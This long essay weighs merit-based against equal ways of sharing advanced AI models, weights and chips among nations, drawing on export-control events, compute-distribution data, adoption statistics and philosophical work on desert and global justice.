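# Merit or equality in sharing advanced AI among nations, and whether one framework can serve both

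## What is being allocated, and who allocates it today

A handful of companies and governments decide which countries can use the most capable AI systems, run them within their borders, or buy the chips to develop competing systems. Most of those companies are American, and most of the rest are Chinese. Before a government outside the United States and China can plan much, it needs to know which models and chips it can get and whose permission it needs.

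People disagree about how to share this access. A merit rule gives a country access according to its qualities or record, such as its skill in using AI or its reliability in guarding it. An equality rule gives every country, or every person, the same claim. Whether one set of rules can satisfy both principles depends partly on what is being shared and who holds it now.

### Models, weights and compute

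A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build such models in the West, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China build models at or near that level. Developers train a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer, so the leading American companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

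Compute is the processing power a model uses, both in training and each time it answers. It comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Analysts often count it in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2023. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips working together, while running a finished model for a modest number of users takes far fewer.

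US officials have at times treated model weights as an export in their own right. A January 2025 rule, since abandoned, controlled the secret weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*.

### Use, hosting and building

A country can have three levels of access to advanced AI. Use means querying a model that someone else runs, usually abroad. Hosting means running the model on machines inside the country. Building means having the chips, electricity, engineers and money to train one.

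Ugandans can use advanced AI but have little other access to it. Those who can pay may subscribe to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, but no big cloud company keeps AI chips in the country for rent. South Africa is the only African country with such chips, according to an Oxford University count described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The count leaves out machines that a university or ministry might own, but these would not bring Uganda near the building level. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, roughly 2 percent of US GDP.

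Hosting is harder to assign to one country, because a data centre has both a location and an owner. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found that Switzerland holds nine positions in the industry through companies headquartered there, but only one through activity on its soil. Vietnam has one through its firms and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link gives a government control. A foreign-owned data centre can also be subject to the law of its owner's country. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, cite the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American agencies demand data from American companies wherever the data centre is.

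Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm AWS and OpenAI have responded to this unease by selling governments packages that promise more domestic control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these packages often change the form of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Some governments may knowingly accept that trade-off. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, observe that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it.

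Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, thinks that inequality in AI has shifted from who can use the technology to who can produce it. A country whose citizens all have chatbots may still have no say in how they are built or on what terms they stay available. Ereli nonetheless judges that many states could afford a national facility for running models, even though they could not train a frontier model alone. A rule for sharing AI therefore has to specify whether it covers using models, running them or training them. Countries could have equal use of AI while only two of them built the models, and a government that wanted a say in the technology would be unlikely to consider that equality.

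Benefit sharing is the usual term for giving other countries part of what AI yields. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, uses it to cover resources for developing AI, use of finished systems, and a share of the financial proceeds. Money could substitute for either of the first two. The paper finds that cash leaves the recipient freest to choose, but it may do nothing for a country that objects to having no part in development.

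### The properties of the good

Chip production became a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing in 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), and new factories take years to build. Demand still exceeds supply, even though the computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, as estimated in *AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A chip installed in one country's data centre is unavailable to other countries. After Washington reopened some sales to China, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, and examined whether these would reduce the supply to American customers.

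CNAS concludes from the shortage that every chip should go to its highest-value use. That is a merit rule, and scarcity alone does not justify it, because people also ration scarce things equally. But splitting compute equally is also a problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. An even split among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each roughly 89,000, including states without the electricity or the engineers to run them. Training also works better when compute is concentrated. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed saw no point in spreading capacity everywhere when so few customers do groundbreaking development.

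Model weights, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, and giving one user a copy takes nothing away from another. Clare and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models, hundreds of millions of times in total. Scarcity is therefore no reason to refuse anyone a copy, and a refusal has to rest on the danger of misuse, the developer's lost income or a government's wish to stay ahead. Running a large model still takes scarce chips, so the weights are of little use to a ministry that has no chips and cannot rent any.

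A supplier can end online access to a model in an afternoon, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two models for every customer after a US government order, since withdrawn, and asked AWS to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. An equal right to a service is worth less to a country that depends on AI if the supplier can stop the service at will. But online access also lets a supplier worried about misuse correct a mistake about a customer later, which it can't do after publishing the weights.

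The same model can help a hospital or a hacker. Clare and colleagues list healthcare, education and agriculture among the fields that stand to gain, and surveillance and bioweapons among the risks. Developers try to separate good uses from bad ones with guardrails, which are built-in refusals of dangerous requests. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that Anthropic's Fable 5 was essentially its stronger Mythos model with guardrails added. Reports soon followed that users could override them. If guardrails worked perfectly, a supplier could offer the safe version to everyone and would have little reason to ask who was trustworthy. Because they don't, a fair rule has to weigh the hospital's claim to the model together with the risk that a hacker will misuse it.

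### Who decides now

No single body allocates access to AI, but the US Commerce Department comes closest. It licenses exports of advanced chips, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that its requirements depend on the destination and sometimes on where the buyer's parent company is located. The June order extended the department's controls to models and to the service of providing them, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department later dropped those controls. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says it is still unsettled whether a company has "exported" anything when someone abroad types a prompt and gets a reply. If it hasn't, the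 department has much less power over the use of models than over chips.

The developers decide which countries to serve, at what price, with which version of a model, and whether to publish the weights. The US government also has some influence over these decisions through a voluntary pre-release review of new models, which it set up around the time of the June order.

Cloud companies decide where to put data centres and which chips to install in each, and they can deny a customer access. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Not all of that is for rent, since Meta and Google use much of it themselves. The cloud companies in turn depend on chipmakers. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of all AI compute by Stanford HAI's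 count, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

Chinese developers that publish their model weights, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, choose what to release and when, but give up control over who gets it. Any government can then run the model on whatever hardware it has, and neither China nor the United States can take the files back. Developers can still withhold future versions by no longer publishing them.

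### Where the compute and the developers are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, and about 18 percent in all other countries combined. The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on the same data in the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, puts that share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but relies on weaker ones.

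China's share is even smaller when chips are counted by owner. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure omits smuggled chips, which may be a serious omission because Epoch AI's median estimate of them, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of all the compute in China. None of these numbers measures who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since a laboratory in Lagos, for example, can rent a cluster in Texas.

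Developers are concentrated in the same two countries. BestHub's *2026 AI Index*, a summary of the Stanford report, lists 50 leading models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The concentration is greater when models are weighted by training compute. Using Epoch AI's database up to August 2026, the writer Dror Poleg calculates that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

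For the remaining countries, the most useful map comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed every region where six large American and Chinese cloud companies rented out computing, and noted which Nvidia chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries had AI chips. They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer in each.

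| Group | Members in October 2023 | Chips for rent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | United States, China and 15 others, including France, India, Japan and the United Kingdom | A100 or H100, suited to training models |
| Compute South | 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Switzerland | Only the older V100, suited mainly to running models |
| Compute Desert | All other countries, including Norway and Qatar | None |

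The names match geography only loosely, since Switzerland is in the South and India is in the North. The method is also rough. It counts regions rather than chips, so a site with a few dozen processors counts as much as one with many thousands, and it leaves out private clusters and the chips Google designs for itself. The interviewees expected better data to show a wider American lead. They said training chips are concentrated where the first big customers were because developers can send training jobs across an ocean with little loss, while chips used to respond to users are spread more evenly because they work better close to those users.

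ITPro reports that in the team's later census, 33 countries had AI chips for rent and 24 of them had chips suitable for training. Brazil was by then the only host in South America, although the 2023 list had included Argentina, Chile and Peru because they had V100s. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the number of countries as 32 and reports that American companies run 87 of the sites. Lehdonvirta, speaking to the NZ Herald, compared compute producers to oil producers, whose control of a critical resource has given them outsized influence abroad.

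### Price and alliance

Much of today's allocation follows price rather than any deliberate standard of merit or equality. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* applies a United Nations test for broadband to ChatGPT, counting a service as affordable if it costs no more than 2 percent of national income per person. By that test, the $20-a-month plan is affordable only where income per person is at least $12,000 a year. A year of the $200-a-month plan costs more than the average annual income in Uganda, Tanzania, Pakistan or Haiti. The test is harsh because it ignores free versions and open models. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, an option that Clare and colleagues discuss.

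Alliances matter most when chips are allocated in bulk. In October 2023, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar had five cloud regions between them, none of which offered AI chips for rent. By 2026, according to Ereli, several Gulf states were among the world's largest single buyers of AI infrastructure. They had capital and cheap energy, and in May 2025 they struck deals with Washington that tied chips to security guarantees, investment and political alignment.

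Both mechanisms partly resemble a merit rule. Those who can do the most with a chip will often bid the most for it, and governments tend to trust their allies. But a bid also depends on the bidder's wealth, so a poor country with an excellent use for a model loses to a rich one with a trivial use. An ally may also guard its chips less well than a country outside the alliance would.

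## What merit can mean when the candidate is a country

People who want to allocate AI by merit may mean any of four qualities. A country may have contributed to AI, so that others owe it something in return. Philosophers call this kind of claim desert. A country may be capable, meaning it would produce more than others with the same access. It may be trustworthy, meaning it is unlikely to misuse the technology or pass it on. Or it may have a record of good conduct, such as respecting rights or accepting safety rules. These qualities often belong to different countries.

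### Merit depends on a purpose

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen complained in "Merit and Justice" (2000) that meritocracy, whatever its virtues, is an unclear idea, a remark quoted at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023). Sen argued that merit cannot be defined until a society has decided what it wants to achieve. An action then has merit if it serves those aims, and rewarding it encourages people to do more of the same. A society that cares about inequality as well as total output should therefore count an action's effect on inequality when it judges merit. Sen thought people usually skip the step of deciding on aims and treat merit as a fixed quality that some people have and others lack.

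Aristotle argued that the best flutes should go to the best players, whatever their birth. David Miller, in *Armstrong on justice, well-being and natural resources* (2021), gives the reason Aristotle left out, which is presumably the pleasure of everyone who hears the music. Flutes are an easy case because they have one obvious use, while advanced AI has many. If the aim is new medicines, a country's merit lies in good laboratories. If the aim is to keep chips away from a hostile army, it lies in honest customs officers. If the aim is to raise incomes where they are lowest, Malawi may have more merit than Switzerland.

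Aristotle also held that shares should be proportional to merit. Suppose three candidates share 100 units, and one has twice the merit of each of the others. That candidate gets 50 units and the others get 25 each. The same calculation works with any measure of merit, so it doesn't show which measure to use.

### Deserving and qualifying

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a claim of desert normally has three parts: someone who deserves (S), the thing they deserve, and a fact about them (B) that makes them deserve it. Most theorists hold that B must lie in the past or present. A student can deserve a high mark for an essay she has written, but not for one she will write next year. Many also hold that S must be responsible for B. Qualifications don't have to meet either condition, because they matter for what the candidate will do, regardless of how the candidate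 acquired them.

Norway is a good place for data centres because it has cold air and plenty of hydropower. That qualifies it to host AI, but although Norwegians built the dams, they can't take credit for the climate or the rivers. Entitlement, by contrast, depends on rules already in force, so a buyer with a valid American export licence is entitled to its chips even if it doesn't deserve them or have a good use for them.

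Capability and trustworthiness are qualifications. Good conduct can count as a basis for desert, as a past record to reward, or as a qualification, as a sign of future behaviour. People easily confuse the two, with some justification. Miller points out that someone who has improved a resource will probably go on improving it, so a record that grounds a claim of desert is often also evidence of qualification.

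### Measures and how to game them

If merit means **desert**, a country deserves access to the extent that its people helped create AI and have not yet had a fair return. An allocator could add up the country's inputs, such as research papers, chipmaking equipment, hours of data labelling and text in the training sets. But many of these inputs are indispensable. There would be almost no frontier chips if either Dutch lithography machines or Taiwanese factories were missing, so each country could claim credit for nearly the whole output. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on meritocracy raises the same difficulty about a worker and a factory owner, neither of whom could make anything alone. Governments could also buy credit, for instance by offering tax breaks to companies that move their headquarters. Switzerland would score far higher if the allocator counted company headquarters rather than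 activity on Swiss soil.

**Capability.** A country's capability here is the value it would gain from one more unit of access. If V(a) is the value it produces with an amount of access a, its capability is V(a + 1) − V(a). A country with huge total output may score low if it already has more chips than it can use well. Since nobody can observe the gain in advance, an allocator would have to estimate it from the number of engineers, the electricity supply, the share of firms using AI, or the results of a trial allocation. A government could inflate some of these by buying subscriptions that nobody uses or running pointless jobs on its machines.

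Even an honestly measured score partly reflects who already had access to AI. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who can afford premium AI "borrow" abilities they lack, and may then outperform people who spent years acquiring them. The score may also change what it measures. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale on this problem in credit scoring. Studying a bridge does not change it, but a lender who labels someone a risk and charges them more for a loan makes default more likely. Similarly, a country that receives few chips because of a low score may lose its engineers to countries with more, and score lower the next time.

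A **trustworthy** country is unlikely to misuse its access or let others take it. Possible measures include past chip smuggling, enforcement of export laws, and security audits of data centres. But a buyer can keep its country's record clean by routing forbidden purchases through companies elsewhere, and an allocator can learn almost nothing from the clean record of a country that has never held frontier chips. The supplier usually decides what counts as misuse, as the US government does when it sorts countries into groups for export licensing.

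**Good conduct** covers a country's wider behaviour, whether or not it bears on the AI the country is asking for. An allocator could use human rights ratings, or check whether the country has signed safety agreements and let inspectors in. The easiest way to game such a test is to sign agreements without enforcing them. A country can have good conduct without being trustworthy, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. A monarchy that jails its critics may guard its data centres well, while a free country with poor cyberdefences may have its model weights stolen.

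### Wealth and alliance

Money and alliances already steer much of the supply of AI, and both can look like merit.

Some economists measure a producer's contribution by what customers will pay for the product. The entry on meritocracy gives a counterexample: people will pay far more for a diamond ring than for a jug of water, though the seller of water plausibly contributes more. When countries bid for chips, each country's offer also depends on its wealth. Some of that wealth comes from what economists call rent, income that an owner receives without contributing anything. Someone who charges people to pick fruit from wild trees earns rent, because the trees would bear fruit anyway. Part of a state's oil revenue is similar. One way to separate wealth from capability is to imagine giving every bidder the same budget and ask which would make the best use of the chips.

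Alliance fails as a basis for merit for a different reason. Under the aboutness principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* credits to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a subject can deserve something only because of a fact about that subject. An alliance is a fact about two countries. If China rather than the United States controlled the best chips, Pakistan would probably move up the queue and Japan would move down it, though nothing about the engineers or police of either country had changed. An alliance can still be evidence of trustworthiness, since allies share intelligence and help each other catch smugglers. But then the allocator should check that evidence and accept the same evidence from a country that isn't an ally.

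Hostility can also make results a poor measure of merit. The entry on meritocracy describes Daryl, the most skilled applicant for a job at a widget factory. He would produce fewer widgets than a less skilled rival because his racist colleagues would obstruct him. He is still the better candidate, even if someone who cares only about output would hire the rival. Similarly, an embargo can hurt a country's results, and an allocator who marks the country down for them penalizes it a second time for the embargo.

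### Whether a country can deserve anything

A country can be more or less qualified, depending on how many engineers and how much electricity it has. Whether it can deserve anything is a harder question. Feinberg saw no conceptual barrier to non-persons deserving things, and people do say that a beautiful ancient city deserves preservation. Other philosophers regard this as loose talk. When someone says that the mountain K2 deserves its fearsome reputation, they mean only that the reputation is accurate. If desert requires responsibility, a country can deserve something only if its people can be responsible for things together.

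Akhtar (2009), reviewing Miller's *National Responsibility and Global Justice*, sets out Miller's two models of how members of a nation could be collectively responsible. In a like-minded group, members share a purpose and act knowing that the others support them. In a cooperative practice, people take part in a common arrangement and benefit from it, so they share responsibility for its results. Akhtar doubts that the citizens of a country are like-minded enough, or that like-mindedness would make all of them answerable for what some of them do. Ulaş, in *Miller's Models and their Applicability to Nations*, argues that neither model fits nations. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, rejects both as accounts of any kind of collective responsibility.

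For AI, the cooperative practice model is the more plausible of the two. Taiwan's government helped found the chip manufacturer TSMC, so Taiwanese taxpayers carried part of the risk, including those who knew nothing about chips. The model fits less well for a country whose AI industry consists of two private companies and their foreign investors.

Even Miller does not think anyone can rank nations by what they deserve. For natural resources, he notes, that would require showing that the benefits the French and the Peruvians draw from their resources stand in the same ratio as the labour each people put into improving them. He calls such a claim "highly implausible", partly because countries have no common standard for valuing what they own. He defends the weaker view that people who have improved a thing have a strong claim to control it, though others may sometimes override that claim. A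 woman who carves a model ship, for example, should normally decide where it goes, but others could require her to give it up if the wood turned out to contain a rare element vital to medicine. Critics would weaken the claim further. Armstrong (2015), in *Against 'permanent sovereignty' over natural resources*, denies that improvement can justify full national ownership, and Heyward and Lenzi, in *Special Claims from Improvement*, hold that improvers need not receive the full market value of what they have improved. Applied to AI, Miller's argument helps the United States more than it helps any applicant, because it supports a claim to keep what one has made and most countries are asking for technology they did not make.

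John Rawls made an argument in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that might seem to support the idea that countries can deserve their wealth. He held that a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, which includes its institutions and traditions and its members' industriousness and civic virtues. He imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it for the other's benefit. His reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) reconstructs it, was respect for the decisions of both peoples. He did not argue that rich peoples deserve their wealth. He also accepted a duty to help societies that cannot yet sustain decent institutions, but that duty ends once they can. One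 could easily extend his argument to AI and say that a country that trained engineers and maintained its power grid should not have to share its chips with one that chose to do neither.

Pogge (2004), in *Incoherence & Theories of Justice*, replies that national decisions often harm people who did not make them. Some were not yet born, and others live under governments that gave them no say. Within a single country, Rawls himself refused to let children lose their basic opportunities because their parents had been irresponsible. Pogge sees no good reason to treat children differently when it is their government that has been irresponsible. A teenager in Turkmenistan, for example, had no part in the decisions that left the country with a slow and censored internet.

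Pogge also attacks Rawls's claim that the causes of poverty are local, which he calls the "purely domestic poverty thesis". Rawls inferred this from the fact that poor countries with similar resources perform very differently. Pogge compares this inference to that of a teacher who sees that some pupils do better than others and concludes that the quality of the teaching makes no difference. International rules affect every country's results, and they also shape domestic politics. For years, rich states let their companies claim tax deductions for bribes to officials in poor countries, which encouraged the corruption that Rawls counted as a local failing. In AI the outside influence is unusually direct. Whether a government benefits from training a thousand machine-learning engineers depends partly on whether the US government will license the chips they need, and on how many of them Californian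 companies hire.

These replies weaken the case for national desert but don't refute it. The teacher in Pogge's analogy is one cause of the pupils' results, and the pupils' own work is another. Pogge also accepts that a self-governing people should bear more of the consequences of its choices than outsiders do. Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, adds that critics who call membership of a nation "morally arbitrary" are assuming what they need to prove. But applying desert would require working out how much of a country's success came from its own choices, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

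Pogge's objections apply much less to capability and trustworthiness. Patients want a surgeon with steady hands, however she came by them. But if countries started from unequal positions, an allocator who picks the most capable can claim only that the choice is useful, not that the others had a fair chance.

### Four hard cases

**China** does well on desert and capability. Its developers have given away model weights that people across the world use. It has many skilled engineers and fewer advanced chips than they could use, so an extra chip may add more there than in the United States. Washington, a rival, restricts China's chip supply on grounds of trust, because officials fear military use. A neutral allocator might share that fear, but would have to ask the same question about the American armed forces, which also use AI. On good conduct, China's surveillance of its own citizens counts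 heavily against it, even if its army had no interest in AI.

Estonia, a well-run country of about 1.4 million people that provides nearly all its public services online, would probably use AI well and guard it carefully. But if an allocator measures total output, Estonia will lose to almost any large country, however badly run. If the allocator instead scores countries on quality and gives equal shares to equal scores, Estonia could receive as much as Germany, which has about sixty times as many people. A large federation would then gain by applying as a dozen separate states. The natural fix is to multiply the quality score by population, but that brings in the idea that each person counts the same, which belongs to the equality rule.

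In **Kenya**, workers labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI so that its systems could learn to filter such material out. If contribution creates a claim, the aboutness principle implies that this one belongs to the workers, and better wages would reward them more directly than giving the Kenyan government a cluster of chips. A wider argument for the country as a whole starts from the fact, stressed by Crowcroft and colleagues, that developers trained their models on knowledge the public produced over centuries. On that view nearly every country has contributed, and desert starts to resemble an equal claim, though a strict count of words would favour the English-speaking countries. On present capability, Kenya would rank well below China because it has far fewer engineers and data centres.

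**The United Arab Emirates** is rich enough to buy chips, power stations and foreign engineers, and once they are in place its capability is real. Its claim is much weaker if merit means what a country deserves, since a good part of the money came from oil. Its trustworthiness depends on how well it keeps the security promises it made to Washington, and its treatment of dissidents would count against it on conduct. If an allocator counts bought capability, every poor country can complain that it could have become just as capable with the same money.

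### Why "allocate by merit" is not one rule

Capability and trustworthiness conflict most sharply, because the skills that let a country do great good with AI also let it do great harm. Desert conflicts with capability where people did necessary work but did not become able to use the result, as in Kenya. Good conduct can conflict with both forward-looking senses of merit, capability and trustworthiness, since a repressive state may be productive and careful with its chips.

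The allocation depends heavily on how merit is defined. Suppose two countries apply for 100 units of compute. Country A scores 3 for capability and 1 for trustworthiness, and country B scores 1 for capability and 3 for trustworthiness. If the allocator divides the compute in proportion to capability, A receives 75 units. If it uses trustworthiness instead, A receives 25. If it multiplies the two scores, each country receives 50. If it first excludes every country that scores below 2 for trustworthiness, A receives nothing. Each of these is a merit rule, and each is consistent with Aristotle's arithmetic. To choose among them, the allocator has to decide what the AI is for, as Sen asked.

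## The argument for giving access to those who can use it best

An allocator who wants AI to do as much good as possible has an obvious rule to hand, which is to give more access to the countries that can produce more with it. The case for this capability rule doesn't depend on any country deserving anything. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Compute is scarce, so a chip that goes to one country is unavailable to the rest.
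2. What a country gets out of compute depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, electricity, data and institutions it needs to turn access into results.
3. Absorptive capacity differs greatly between countries.
4. The gains, such as new medicines, cheaper software and scientific discoveries, spread to other countries.
5. Giving compute to the most capable countries therefore leaves everyone better off.

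The chip shortage of 2026 supports the first premise, at least until new factories can meet demand. The other three premises need more evidence.

### What a country needs before AI is useful

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), AI works best where infrastructure is reliable, schools are good, institutions are strong and data exist in local languages. The Bank calls these complements, the economist's term for goods that are worth more together, like cars and roads. Developing countries are often short of all of them, and the Bank expects AI to raise their productivity only slowly until that changes.

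How much capacity a country needs depends on what it wants to do with AI. The Bank distinguishes between adopting existing tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the technology by building frontier models. Each step takes more money, skill and infrastructure than the one before. Adopting a tool can take very little, because some of what the Bank calls "small AI" reaches farmers by text message or voice call on a basic phone. The second premise is therefore much stronger for building AI than for using it.

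The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that technology is no longer the biggest bottleneck, since cloud services have made powerful tools cheaper and easier to get. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 0.6 percent of its data-centre capacity, and about 900 million people there are offline. In India, 23 percent of formal firms report using some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States. The Bank attributes the slow uptake in South Asia to unreliable electricity, slow broadband and gaps in adult literacy. It also lends governments money to fix such problems, which doesn't discredit its diagnosis but is a reason to look for other evidence.

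### Exposure in 141 countries

The widest comparison of countries comes from Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, who estimated how much of each country's present work AI could speed up. They call this exposure. Each of 40 groups of occupations gets a score e for the share of its work that AI could affect, and a country's exposure is the average score weighted by the number of workers c in each group:

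exposure = Σ(c × e) / Σc

If 30 percent of a country's workers had jobs scoring 0.5 and the rest had jobs scoring 0.1, its exposure would be 0.22. The scores come from researchers at the International Labour Organization, who started from a Polish list of 29,753 work tasks. They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the rest.

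Luxembourg had the highest exposure of the 141 countries, at 0.37, largely because of its banks, and Burundi had the lowest, at 0.14. Most of the difference comes from office work. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61 percent of workers in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. Taken separately, the white-collar share explains 91 percent of the variation in exposure between countries, and income per person explains 77 percent. *The AI Pyramid* (Khatri and Khanal, 2026) cites another estimate, that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries. The World Bank thinks AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026).

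These figures support the third premise less directly than they seem to, because exposure measures existing jobs. A district with no doctor scores low because it has no medical work for AI to speed up. Yet a tool that could recognise pneumonia might do more good there than in a Luxembourg hospital. The study also treats each occupation as identical everywhere, and it has no figures for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia.

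### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, with 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Individual countries differ far more. The Thai news site RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI* (2026) gives 73.3 percent for the United Arab Emirates and 13.4 percent for Thailand.

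Microsoft reports that the gap in AI use between North and South widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. But use grew by about a quarter in both groups over that time, so the North's rate stayed at roughly 1.8 times the South's. Microsoft extrapolated all these numbers from activity on its platforms, and Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

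In September 2025, Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its share of population would predict, Indonesia 0.36 times, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. In Anthropic's data, a country with 1 percent more GDP per person has about 0.7 percent more use per person, so ten times the income goes with about five times the use. Anthropic (2026) repeated in January that GDP per person explains the pattern well. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the company's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that GDP per person did not explain use well among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. The correlation seems to depend heavily on the contrast between the richest and poorest countries.

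Murugan and colleagues compared their exposure scores with 2025 data from OpenAI and early 2026 data from Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI publishes only a ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person. The most exposed fifth of countries averaged the 87th percentile of that ranking, and the least exposed fifth averaged the 15th. An exposure score 0.10 higher was associated with twelve times as much Claude use per person and about 20 percentage points more adoption on Microsoft's measure. But once Murugan and colleagues accounted for income and the share of white-collar workers, exposure added almost nothing to the prediction of AI use. Rich countries with many office workers use AI more, and the data can't separate the effect of office work from that of income.

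### Is the limit capacity or access?

People in a country may use AI little because they lack the electricity, training or suitable work to do much with it, even if they can get a good model. Or they may be able to use a good model but find it too expensive, unavailable, or poor in their language. The first explanation would support the capability rule, while the second would be a reason to widen access. Rich countries have more capacity and better access, so a correlation between income and use fits either explanation. Telling them apart requires a case where capacity varies but access does not, or the reverse.

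People across the American states have nearly equal access to AI, with the same products, prices and main language, but use still varies between states. An Anthropic report found that states with more computer and mathematical professionals use Claude more, which is decent evidence that skills and type of work matter when access is equal. It also found that the states were converging fast enough to equalise use per person in two to five years if the trend lasts, while the gaps between countries persisted. The differences behind the gap between countries such as Nigeria and Singapore are therefore harder to overcome than those between American states.

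AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models, and reached 40.6 percent by mid-2026. The country's schools and power grid can't have improved that much in a year, but access did. Japan shows a similar pattern, though Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) also credits new national policies there. A Hausa speaker with a degree and a fast connection still gets a worse product than an English speaker, and an earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, found that countries whose main languages have little digital text use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access.

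Both limits are evidently real, and they apply in different places. The same Microsoft report counts nearly four billion people who lack the basics for using AI, and a cheaper subscription would change little for them.

The argument depends most on how much more a country would produce with additional compute, and none of this evidence measures that. The companies count people and messages. A direct test would give similar universities in several countries different amounts of computing time and compare the results some years later. Even Africa's tiny share of data centres is ambiguous, because a shortage of engineers may keep investors away, but engineers may also be leaving because there are so few data centres.

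### The head start

One objection to the capability rule is that, if countries become capable partly by having had access, it rewards those that got access first, and its supporters then describe the result as efficient. Anthropic's figures lend this some support. People in countries with little use of Claude use it disproportionately for coding, while those in heavy-use countries use it for a wider range of tasks, including in education and science. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide* reports the company's warning that heavier and broader use in rich countries could widen global inequality.

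A defender can reply that a head start, however unfair, doesn't change where the next chip would produce the most. Most of today's differences also predate AI. Luxembourg's banks and Burundi's subsistence farms existed long before chatbots. Access also doesn't reliably create skill. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people learned to program with or without a language model. On average, the groups learned equally well. People who used the model to write their solutions covered more material but understood less of it, while those who asked it for explanations understood more.

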